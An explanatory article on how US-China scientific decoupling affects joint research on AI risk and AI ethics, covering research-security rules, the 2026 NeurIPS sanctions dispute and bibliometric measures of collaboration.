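# How Geopolitical Decoupling in Science Affects Joint Research on AI Ethics and AI Risk

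## What scientific decoupling is and what joint AI risk research does

Scientific decoupling is a reduction in research ties between countries below the level expected from their research output. It can result from government rules or from researchers' own caution. Most of the evidence concerns the United States and China, the two largest producers of research on artificial intelligence (AI). Since the late 2010s, both governments have increasingly treated parts of science as a matter of national security, and AI is one of the fields where they are most wary. Over the same period, researchers and officials have grown more worried that AI systems might help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, escape human control, or impose one society's moral assumptions on everyone else. Many of these problems cross borders, so whether people in rival countries can still study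 them together, and how much is lost if they can't, matters for AI as well as for science policy.

Two countries can decouple while their joint output is still growing, so decoupling has to be measured against expected ties. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, estimated how many AI papers each pair of countries would write together if every country kept roughly its total number of collaborations and partners but chose those partners at random. Raw counts don't account for these totals. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians, but the French papers made up almost 15% of Tunisia's collaborations and about 5% of Italy's. Relative to the expected numbers, the United States and China drifted apart between 2000 and 2021, even though they wrote more papers together. France, Italy, the Netherlands,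 Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. A country whose researchers have growing ties with both rivals at once is a bridge country. The United Kingdom and Germany moved closer only to the United States.

### Science, trade and chips

The word "decoupling" on its own has several other meanings. In Axios' *The stakes of a swift U.S.-China decoupling* (2020), it means both the unwinding of economic dependence and new barriers to scientific collaboration. Trade decoupling concerns goods and supply chains and is hard to carry out. Two doctoral students at the University of Manchester, writing for the Internet Governance Project in 2025, give the example of Samsung, which assembles smartphones in Vietnam but still needs components from China. Chip decoupling is narrower. In October 2022, the US government barred exports to China of the most advanced processors for training AI, and a year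 later it extended the ban to the weaker versions Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule.

Neither kind of decoupling stops a researcher in Beijing from writing a paper with one in Boston. The chip rules do affect research indirectly, since a laboratory without the processors can't repeat some experiments run by a laboratory that has them. But different kinds of decoupling can move in opposite directions. In *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance*, Han, Jiang and Mei (2022) measured technology decoupling by patent citations, treating it as complete when patents filed in one country never cite patents filed in the other. By that measure, the two countries became steadily more integrated from 2000 until about 2018, while Gallo and colleagues find that the two countries' AI research grew more separate during those years.

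### Coordination and collaboration

"Cooperation" is also a loose term. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) divides it into coordination, where the parties agree on goals and pursue them separately, and collaboration, where they do the work jointly.

Their example of coordination is the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), from the AI Seoul Summit. In it, ministers from 27 countries, not including China, and a representative of the European Union affirmed a shared intent to steer AI toward good uses. Each signatory then acts on that intent at home and by its own means.

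Their example of collaboration is joint testing by the US and UK AI safety institutes. An AI safety institute, whatever its current name, is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Its tests, called safety evaluations, measure what a system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. In autumn 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by the US company Anthropic, before its public release. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development, as well as its safeguards. Even in this collaboration, each institute ran its own tests, though they worked together to improve the methods and interpret the findings, and produced a single report. The UK institute chose not to publish its biology results.

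The difference between coordination and joint research is easy to miss when governments count declarations as progress. Two rivals can sign the same declaration without ever exchanging a dataset, and a rule against joint projects may leave their coordination intact.

### What a foreign partner adds

Decoupling could affect three kinds of joint work: technical research on AI risk, safety evaluation, and the cross-cultural study of AI ethics. Foreign partners are useful in each for somewhat different reasons.

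Technical research on AI risk looks for ways to make AI systems safer or to make agreements about them enforceable. Partners contribute mostly skill, methods and criticism to this work. *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (2024) describes members of international teams as contributing different resources, creativity and knowledge. A well-known example in AI is the research laboratory Microsoft set up in China in 1998, where a team led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced the training of large neural networks. Because that work improved AI's capabilities rather than its safety, it is evidence of little more than where talented researchers work.

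Verification is a better example of work in which a partner is hard to replace. A verification mechanism lets one country check that another is keeping its commitments, such as those on how it trains AI systems. If one side designs the mechanism alone, the other has good reason to distrust it. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements in the Joint Verification Experiment, and Bucknall and colleagues identify AI verification as an area that may suit cooperation between rivals today. They also report that a large majority of AI safety research by Americans has no foreign co-author, which somewhat limits how much of the field decoupling could directly disrupt.

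Research meant to make AI systems safer can also make them more capable. This effect, called capability spillover, gives governments a particular reason to hesitate over joint work on AI risk. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. The technique improves both the model's behaviour and its performance, so a rival who helps develop it also gets a more useful model.

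In safety evaluation, a partner may contribute something more concrete, such as access to a model that others can't examine or tests that nobody else has. In the 2024 test of Claude, the US institute drew its cyber tasks from a public collection, while the UK institute also used privately developed ones. Unpublished tasks are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, which includes vast amounts of public text. Partners can also help test models in more languages. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the US company Meta, in October and November 2024. They used three benchmarks, including one in fourteen languages, and their experts met every week. They knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model, and ran the exercise mainly to learn how to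 test together. The exercise is evidence that friendly governments can test models jointly, but it doesn't show that joint testing finds more dangers.

When a government body vouches for a model made by a company in its own country, other governments have to take its word or test the model themselves. A result that two countries' institutes agree on should be easier to trust, particularly if each ran its own tests first. This benefit should be largest between rivals, who trust each other least, but the published joint tests come from countries on good terms.

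Cross-cultural AI ethics studies what people in different societies want from AI systems and what they would consider a wrong. It is partly the study of knowledge systems, meaning communities' concepts, standards of evidence and moral traditions. One practical use is pluralistic alignment, the attempt to design AI systems that represent or serve several sets of values instead of one. A domestic team can translate a questionnaire and recruit respondents abroad, but it may lack a colleague who can say that a question makes no sense to respondents because the translated word for "privacy" or "fairness" carries a different idea. Foreign partners also help researchers gain access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), advocates of that agreement value the access it gives American researchers in China, including social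 scientists, whom Chinese authorities have restricted more than others. The Seoul ministers recognized a need for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, and said they wanted developers to reflect such diversity in how they design and deploy AI. These commitments are not findings about what monocultural research misses.

### From the 1979 agreement to the first talks on AI

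Scientific exchange between the United States and China is older than their diplomatic relations. *From Collaboration to Controversy* (DeMarco, 2024) recounts that small scholarly visits grew after Richard Nixon and Zhou Enlai signed the Shanghai Communiqué in 1972. In July 1978, President Carter's science adviser led a delegation to Beijing that included the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation. On 31 January 1979, weeks after the two governments established relations, Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement, the first major agreement between them. The White House wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, while Deng wanted to modernize the economy. Richard Atkinson, then head of the National Science Foundation, recalled that "we really believed that international science cooperation was just a good thing."

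The agreement is a framework for about thirty agency protocols and forty sub-agreements. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits it with also encouraging ties between universities and laboratories well beyond government. From 2005 to about 2017, the U.S.-China scientific partnership grew faster than any other between two countries, according to *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (2025) from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for continued engagement. Throughout, far more people went from China to the United States than the reverse. In 2023, there were still about 124,000 Chinese graduate students in the United States and a reported 469 American students in China.

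American officials had misgivings from the start. DeMarco traces today's complaints about military uses, secretive institutions and the protection of visiting researchers to the early years of the agreement, when the two sides negotiated around them. American officials lost patience in the late 2010s. In 2017 US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came from projects under the agreement and that China had commercialized without benefit to American firms. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of scientists, many of them of Chinese origin. World Politics Review notes that the department dropped it in 2022 after mostly unsuccessful prosecutions.

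This policy is generally called research security, and it consists of rules and checks meant to stop foreign states from exploiting a country's research. It can have an unintended chilling effect, in which researchers avoid lawful collaboration because they fear scrutiny or punishment. *A half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'* (2022) found that research affinity between the two countries, a measure that does not simply follow the number of joint papers, had been rising overall but began to fall in most disciplines around 2019. The paper presents a chilling effect as one possible explanation that needs careful examination before it is accepted.

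Britain and China have also reduced scientific cooperation. UK Research and Innovation, the British funding agency, spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022, according to The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. China has restricted foreigners' access to its data, and in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan. The Quincy Institute reports that some Chinese research groups now choose to avoid American partners. The 1979 US-China science agreement lapsed in August 2024. The two governments revived it that December for basic research only, and ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* lists AI among the technologies the revived agreement excludes.

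While the scientific relationship shrank, official talks about AI began. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit hosted by Britain in November 2023. Later that month, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to set up government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to both governments' accounts, as reported by PBS, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to US restrictions. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) records no decisions and no joint statement. In November 2024 the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was coordination on a matter of the highest importance, but it involved no shared research.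 Scientists meanwhile kept up their own meetings, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that has issued joint calls for cooperation. These meetings are Track II dialogues, in which people who hold no official position discuss matters that concern their governments.

### From a restriction to poorer knowledge

The argument that decoupling damages knowledge of AI risk depends on several steps. A government restricts some form of cooperation, and researchers respond by changing whom they work with or what they work on. Joint work then declines, and as a result knowledge of AI risk becomes poorer or people in other countries trust it less. Each step may not lead to the next, so evidence that one has happened does not show that the next has.

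A restriction may change very little. Han and colleagues examined US sanctions on Chinese organizations and found that, as of 2019, decoupling had not followed in the technologies concerned. They measured patent citations and studied mostly companies, so the result doesn't apply directly to university researchers, who may well be more easily deterred. Researchers may also change partners without collaborating less internationally. American co-authorship with researchers in the European Union grew between 2017 and 2024 as joint papers with China declined.

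Joint research can also decline for reasons that have little to do with restrictions. More than 35% of Chinese publications had a foreign co-author in 2000, but fewer than 18% did in 2023, according to the Quincy Institute. This is partly because Chinese science became strong enough to need foreign collaborators less. The pandemic also interrupted travel in the same years that the new security rules took hold. A drop in co-authorship after 2018 is therefore consistent with restrictions reducing joint research, but doesn't prove that they did.

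The last link is the least certain, because knowledge can spread without co-authorship. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of a device that prevents unauthorized nuclear detonation, without any joint research. Open publication also shares knowledge without collaboration. Gallo and colleagues identify a pattern they call knowledge integration, in which citations between two countries strengthen relative to expectation while co-authorship weakens. Between the United States and China, however, both fell behind expectation up to 2021. Chinese AI researchers still build on American papers, according to the Quincy Institute, although the Manchester students writing for the Internet Governance Project say that fewer Chinese publications cite US research than a few years ago.

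How well publication can make up for lost collaboration probably depends on the kind of work. A paper can describe a training method, and anyone with enough computing power can then try it. But the UK institute withheld biology results in 2024, and a government that distrusts the institute would have little reason to believe those results even if they were published.

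## How restrictions change what researchers do

American research security rules mostly apply to what a professor and a colleague in Shanghai need to write a paper on AI risk together, such as grants, equipment, unpublished data, visas, and the services of a journal or conference. No American law generally forbids the collaboration itself. Each rule binds different people, and most discourage much more collaboration than they forbid.

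### American rules

Funding rules affect the most researchers. Under NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum of January 2021, scientists who apply for federal research grants must disclose their foreign appointments, funding and other support. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also bars members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federally funded projects. These programs are backed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and reward researchers for acts such as passing on intellectual property or hiding a second job. Co-authoring papers does not count as membership. Scientists can therefore keep most foreign ties if they disclose them, but they may lose the grant or face a fraud charge if they leave one out.

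The Defense Department goes further and names institutions. In July 2026 it added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University to its list of foreign institutions "engaging in problematic activities", according to *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The list now has 130 entries, 88 of them Chinese. The department presents it as a defence against unauthorized technology transfer, but a Chinese government researcher quoted in the report objects that it now covers universities well outside the traditional defence sector. Under a 2023 policy, the department's reviewers look at an applicant's ties to listed institutions, including recent joint papers, and may ask for changes before they fund a project. Professors without Pentagon funding can still work with Fudan, but those who hope to apply for it in a few years have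 a reason not to.

The US government's sanctions and trade lists affect research differently, though people often confuse them. Suppliers need a licence to send American goods, software or controlled technology to an organization on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list) is much stricter, because Americans may not do business with anyone on it or provide them with services. A separate Treasury list covers Chinese companies that the department links to the military or to surveillance, and it only stops Americans from trading in their securities. Huawei is on the Entity List and the securities list, neither of which prohibits writing a paper with a Huawei engineer.

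Export rules also apply to knowledge shared inside the United States. If a laboratory in Boston shows controlled source code to a Chinese doctoral student, this counts as an export to China, called a deemed export, and the laboratory may need a licence. Published information is exempt, and so is fundamental research whose results the researchers are free to publish. This exemption covers nearly all academic work on AI ethics and most academic work on AI safety. It is less dependable for projects that use a company's confidential material, as some safety evaluations do, because someone has to check whether the material is controlled. Under a separate rule for health data, the National Institutes of Health has barred institutions in China and several other countries from its controlled-access databases since April 2025.

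The United States has for years limited visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it associates with China's policy of merging civilian and military technology, as InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) notes. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would also "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but President Trump later said that he wanted Chinese students to keep coming. Such shifts in policy make it hard for applicants to plan.

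Investigations also affect people who may have broken no rules. Under the China Initiative, the authorities arrested several scientists over their ties to collaborators or institutions in China. Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research* describes how this caused fear among researchers of Chinese descent that outlasted the programme. According to the Quincy Institute, a US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party began treating co-authorship with Chinese researchers as a security threat in 2024. A committee report doesn't forbid anything, but a university named in one has to explain itself to the people who decide its funding.

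The renewed US-China science agreement offers AI researchers little protection from these restrictions because it excludes AI. The December 2024 text requires reciprocity, closer tracking of project data and a binding way to settle disputes, and the Quincy Institute considers it a model for managed cooperation. The exclusion doesn't make university collaboration on AI illegal, but it leaves nervous administrators with no official programme to cite in support of it.

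### Canada and the European Union

Canada has some of the clearest rules among allied countries. Its *Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2024) combines a list of sensitive fields, which includes AI, with a list of about a hundred research organizations in China, Russia and Iran. The federal granting agencies will not fund a project that advances a sensitive field if anyone on the team is affiliated with a listed organization or receives money from one. The policy doesn't restrict researchers who don't seek federal grants, and applicants can check the lists to see whether a collaboration would make their project ineligible. But it has no exception for AI safety, so a project on preventing misuse may face the same restrictions as one on making models more powerful.

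The European Union chose a softer approach. In May 2024, its Council recommended that member states and universities assess the risks of each partnership without singling out any country. The recommendation isn't binding, and it leaves much more to each university's judgment.

### Chinese rules

China also restricts data, travel and information, and Chinese institutions have an additional form of influence through what they count towards a career.

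Under China's 2021 Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, an organization must pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" or large amounts of personal information abroad. In March 2024 the government exempted data produced in academic cooperation if they contain neither personal information nor important data. Anonymous survey answers about AI would probably qualify, but recorded interviews with named people might not. This matters for the cross-cultural study of AI ethics because researchers often use interviews to find out what respondents meant.

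China's revised counter-espionage law took effect in July 2023 and broadened the definition of spying. Marina Zhang, who studies Chinese innovation at the University of Technology Sydney, told Scientific American that crackdowns in both countries were making researchers more cautious. A foreign scholar might understandably hesitate to ask Chinese colleagues for unpublished details of how a laboratory tests its models, even if nobody has been charged for doing so.

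InfoCom reports that China now allows exit bans lasting months or years for citizens who violate export controls in ways that threaten the country's industrial or technological security. Ordinary conference travel isn't a violation. Officials also give travel advice, which is less clear-cut than formal rules. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

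Career incentives can influence researchers' choices without prohibiting anything. The China Computer Federation, a professional society, grades international conferences and journals, and Chinese universities use its grades when deciding promotions and assessing performance. Researchers can publish in a poorly graded venue but may get less credit for it. The grades became a means of retaliation in 2026, when an American conference appeared to exclude Chinese institutions.

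### The NeurIPS dispute

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is among the most prestigious meetings in machine learning. In 2025 it received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290, according to its own figures. Chinese institutions presented more papers there than American ones that year, The Wire China reports, and Tsinghua University overtook Google as the largest contributor.

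The foundation behind the conference is in California and has to follow US sanctions law wherever it holds the meeting. It had previously excluded only organizations on the SDN list, according to a wire report by Eduardo Baptista. 聯合新聞網's *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議*, which draws on the Chinese magazine Caixin, adds that organizers used to handle such cases one at a time, after accepting a paper.

On 23 March 2026 the organizers published a handbook for that year's authors and reviewers. It said the foundation could not provide services to people representing sanctioned institutions, and so could not accept or publish their papers. The check now came before submission. The handbook also linked to a search tool, run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), that covers many more organizations than the foundation has to exclude. The results include AI companies such as Megvii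 and CloudWalk, which are on a Treasury list that prohibits buying their shares, so the handbook in effect barred their papers too.

Even the press had trouble working out who was affected, and an author at Huawei or SenseTime would have had the same difficulty. The report based on Caixin placed both companies on the SDN list, which would have meant they had been barred all along, while another report from the same outlet said the excluded institutions were on the Entity List.

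HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊* describes how Chinese organizations responded within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation urged all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting to and reviewing for NeurIPS, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues unless the organizers corrected the policy. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal the next day and said it would remove NeurIPS from its own list. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the most influential of the three, stopped taking applications for funding to attend. It also said that NeurIPS 2026 papers would not count as achievements in applications for its own projects. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes a CAST statement that accused the organizers of bringing "political hegemony"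 into academic exchange.

Some of the protest came from outside China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers although the policy didn't affect her, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

On 27 March, four days after the handbook appeared, the organizers apologized, replaced the link and clarified the text. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page attributes the mistake to miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and says nobody intended to go beyond what the law required. The foundation still has to comply with US sanctions. Two researchers who spoke to The Transmitter were open to moving such conferences out of the United States, but moving the meeting alone would achieve little. The 2026 meeting was already due to take place in Sydney, and it is subject to American law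 because of where the foundation is located.

CAST kept its measures after the apology but explained them in milder terms, and its refusal to count NeurIPS papers was narrower than it first sounded. According to 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, scholars could still attend at their own expense or with other funding, and CAST would not interfere with submissions or attach any political or moral meaning to them. Papers from 2025 and earlier would continue to count automatically. Researchers with a 2026 paper could ask the national society for their discipline to assess it, and CAST would follow the society's conclusion. It left open how it would treat papers from 2027 onwards. Universities and other institutions could still set their own rules.

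It is harder to tell how many Chinese researchers stayed away, because by early December 2026, a few days before the opening, there appeared to be no public count of submissions or attendance by country. The programme does show that the break was incomplete. Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to speak in Sydney on 8 December, and 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes him as the first scholar employed at a mainland university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. Other speakers will discuss how to align AI agents with human values and how generative AI affects human knowledge, so Chinese researchers who boycott the meeting will also miss some of the discussion of AI risk and ethics.

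The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) offers a rough comparison. The China Computer Federation had recently lowered the conference's grade from A to B, yet China accounted for more than 4,000 submissions to the 2026 meeting in Bremen, over 60% of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. The article concludes that the federation's grades may matter less to researchers than people assume. That may be right, but without the previous year's figure it is impossible to know whether the downgrade reduced submissions. A lower grade is also a much weaker signal than a public call to boycott.

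Travel to Bremen seems to have been the greater obstacle. China had 669 registrations, two more than Germany, but the reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants in the halls. Bo An, a senior member of the programme committee, told 雷峰网 that visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou had rejected many applicants. This is one organizer's explanation, and the conference did not count attendees. Still, it suggests that researchers can lose contact with foreign colleagues even when they want to attend and the organizers want them there.

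### Why caution goes further than the law

The NeurIPS handbook was apparently too restrictive by mistake, but institutions have good reasons to be overly cautious on purpose. OFAC can fine an organization that didn't know it was breaking the rules. A university that mishandles disclosure on one grant may put many of its other federal grants at risk too. The benefit of any single collaboration is small by comparison and goes mostly to the researchers.

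Suppose a joint project is worth $20,000 to a university, but its lawyers see a 1% chance that officials will later judge it unlawful, which would cost the university $5 million. The expected loss is $50,000, so the university refuses, even though the project is almost certainly legal. These numbers are invented, but they show why unclear rules can do as much damage as harsh ones. If the government stated plainly that such projects were lawful, the 1% would fall close to zero and the university would agree, even if the penalty stayed the same. The lawyers also have a personal reason to be cautious, since they may be blamed for a violation but will hardly ever be blamed for stopping a project.

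Publishers have faced similar restrictions before. In May 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional society, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List. It lifted the restriction within days, once the department had clarified the rule. In 2004 OFAC withdrew a ruling that would have required journals to seek permission to edit papers from countries under embargo. This allowed IEEE journals to keep reviewing and editing work from Iran, Cuba and elsewhere, according to The Transmitter. In both cases an official answer helped. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told the magazine that the NeurIPS organizers could have reported whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

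Among scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, fear of government surveillance was much more common than withdrawal from collaborations in China, as of 2021. *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (2021) surveyed 1,949 faculty members, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at leading US research universities. Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona conducted the study with the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organization. About 51% of respondents of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety that the US government was surveilling them, compared with 12% of the others. Among scientists whose recent research had involved China, about 20% of those of Chinese descent and 12% of the rest had ended or suspended a collaboration there early or unexpectedly.

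A second survey, *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023), covered 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42% were afraid to conduct research. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Avoiding grants is a rational response to disclosure rules, because a scientist who takes no federal money can't make a mistake on a disclosure form, but it also means less research. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages could be too high for the whole group.

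Both surveys date from the China Initiative or its immediate aftermath, and neither was about AI. The evidence on AI researchers in 2026 is mainly testimony. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that he sees very few collaborations between the two countries, if any, and that colleagues wonder whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university, speaking anonymously, said that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side" and that he is careful about contact with Chinese counterparts although all his research is public.

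The same professor has trouble finding applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University and blames the chilling effect. This is plausible, but Chinese graduates also have better reasons to stay in China than they used to. A Carnegie China study of authors at NeurIPS 2025, which InfoCom summarizes, found that 69% of those with a Chinese undergraduate degree now work in China, up from 57% in 2022. The study attributes the increase to more opportunities there and barriers to entering the United States.

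Chinese researchers describe similar caution towards their own authorities. A scientist who has been a NeurIPS area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit in 2026, because others in China might consider it "politically incorrect" and their careers might suffer. He said this in April, after CAST had promised that submitting would carry no political meaning, so if he is right, the promise did not convince those researchers.

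## How far AI research has separated

If researchers have become as cautious as they say, their publications should eventually show it. Collaboration between two countries can be measured by the number of papers they write together, by the share of their output that those papers make up, or by how much they collaborate compared with what chance would produce. These measures can give conflicting results, as they do for the United States and China.

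### Joint papers and their share of output

The simplest measure is the number of joint papers. By that measure, the United States and China have been the world's closest pair in AI since 2008, Gallo and colleagues report. A collapse would be obvious in numbers this large, but sources can disagree about smaller changes. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, found that joint US-China AI papers rose by about 3% from 2020 to 2021. Stanford's count for the same period, reported by the South China Morning Post, fell from above 10,000 to about 9,660. Such differences aren't surprising, because databases cover different journals and conferences and there is no agreed definition of AI. A change of a few percent in one year is therefore weak evidence that collaboration is growing or shrinking.

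The number of joint papers also rises when everyone publishes more. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks papers on 74 critical technologies and found five times as many in 2024 as in 2005. Dividing joint papers by total output corrects for this growth, but requires choosing which country's output to use. France accounts for a much larger share of Tunisia's collaborations than of Italy's, for example, but neither share measures how much French researchers rely on Tunisia or Italy.

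The American share of China's international collaborations in critical technologies has fallen partly because China has added other partners. American scientists took part in nearly half of these collaborations in 2016, and by November 2025 The Strategist put the figure at slightly more than a quarter. If China had 100 foreign collaborations, 50 of them with Americans, and then added 100 with Pakistanis and Saudis, the American share would drop from a half to a quarter without any collaboration ending. Saudi Arabia did rise from 46th to 8th among China's most intensive research partners between 2005 and 2024. But ASPI also finds that the volume of US-China collaboration itself has fallen since 2019.

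In Times Higher Education's *US‑China research shrinks*, the higher education scholar Simon Marginson points out that cross-border research can grow a lot without increasing its share of all papers, if domestic papers grow equally fast. Martins and Schwaag Serger (2023), in *An Age of Disentangled Research?*, found that joint US-China articles in the social sciences and psychology were still growing in number but no longer as a share of publications. In the arts and humanities both figures were rising, from a low level, and in materials science joint articles had dropped steeply. AI ethics draws on philosophy and the social sciences, so it may have separated less than the technical side of the field, but this is only a guess because the figures cover whole disciplines.

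### Measuring ties against chance

To judge whether two countries work together less than expected, Gallo and colleagues estimated how much they would collaborate if countries had no preference for particular partners. Statisticians call such a baseline a null model. Using almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, they built a network for each year of countries linked by joint papers, and then generated 500 random versions of it with a maximum-entropy model. This model preserves, on average, each country's total number of collaborations and its number of partners, and makes everything else as random as possible.

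Averaging over the 500 networks gives an expected number of joint papers for each pair of countries. The team then calculated a z-score:

z = (observed joint papers − expected joint papers) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the number of joint papers varies between random networks. If two countries wrote 800 papers together, the model predicts 1,000, and the standard deviation is 100, the z-score is −2. With a standard deviation of 50, it would be −4. A z-score therefore indicates how hard it is to explain a gap by chance, not what percentage of papers is missing.

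France's ties with Tunisia and Italy show why this is better than counts. Italy had 3,630 international AI collaborations in 2021 and Tunisia had 352. If French researchers had chosen between the two in proportion to those totals, they would have written about ten times as many papers with Italians as with Tunisians, but they wrote fewer than four times as many. Relative to size, France's tie with Tunisia is stronger, as a shared language would suggest. The full model also accounts for the number of partner countries, so the exact figure it predicts would differ somewhat from this rough estimate.

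Gallo and colleagues treat a tie between two countries as significant if its z-score averaged more than 2 between 2017 and 2021. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had only 17, mostly with neighbours or long-standing partners such as Vietnam and Pakistan, even though the two had similar numbers of international collaborations overall. The tie between the United States and China was not significant. Their joint papers multiplied between 2000 and 2021, but the number expected under the study's model grew faster, so the shortfall widened.

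The table applies the same method to other countries. It sorts some of the 30 largest producers of AI research by how their ties changed over those two decades, based on joint papers and citations combined.

| Change in ties, 2000–2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Closer to both (bridge countries) | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
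| Closer to China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

"Closer" refers to the direction of change. India moved away from the United States but still had a significant tie with it at the end of the period. A bridge country's tie with China may have strengthened and still be weak. Bridge countries' ties with China and the United States also strengthened at different rates. Japan's tie with China strengthened faster, while France's tie with the United States did.

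Some of the placements are uncertain. When the team corrected the null model for some of its random variation, the results showed that Australia had moved closer to both powers and Russia had moved away from the United States. The six bridge countries stayed where they were. Official cooperation and co-authorship evidently don't have to go together. Singapore's government AI safety institute tested a model with the American and British institutes in 2024, although the country's researchers had been drifting away from the United States by this measure.

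A more serious difficulty is that most of the biggest AI producers moved apart from one another, as did the biggest within Europe. Britain, Germany, Italy and France all have significant ties with smaller neighbours but not with each other. No government was trying to keep French and German computer scientists apart, and the European Union pays them to work together. The model predicts that very large countries will write a great many papers together, but their researchers may find enough partners at home. Part of the US-China shortfall could therefore be typical of any two big research systems. Gallo and colleagues conclude that the two countries are "holding back" on collaboration, but reluctance and lack of need could produce the same z-score.

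### A separation older than the restrictions

Other studies place the turning point much later. ASPI found that US-China collaboration in critical technologies peaked in 2019. It also calculated what it calls collaboration intensity:

intensity = joint papers ÷ √(output of country A × output of country B)

Joint papers count for less in this formula if authors from third countries took part. If Chinese output quadruples while American output stays the same, the denominator doubles, and the number of joint papers has to double to keep the intensity constant. By this measure, according to The Strategist, US-China collaboration is drifting back to its 2005 level. However, ASPI's seven million papers cover much more than AI. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They describe 2017 to 2021 as a phase of peak collaboration under geopolitical strain,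 followed by "strategic bifurcation" from 2022. In their account, China now leads in the number of publications, but the United States still has more influence on the structure of the network.

These results are compatible with those of Gallo and colleagues, because the number of joint papers between two countries can grow for almost twenty years before peaking, even as it falls further below the number expected by chance. Relative to chance, the separation in AI began around 2000. If the ASPI and Zhang studies are right, the number of joint papers fell about two decades later.

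The restrictions can explain at most part of this divergence, because it was already well under way when the China Initiative began in 2018. The growth of Chinese science is a more likely cause for the earlier period. Hung (2025) calculated that the United States and the EU countries together produced over 57% of the world's AI publications in 2000 and less than 25% in 2025, while China's share rose dramatically. As China published more, any model would predict more joint papers with other countries, but a researcher in Shanghai also had more potential co-authors nearby. Citations also fell behind expectation from 2000 onwards, which supports this explanation because visa and grant rules don't stop anyone from citing a paper.

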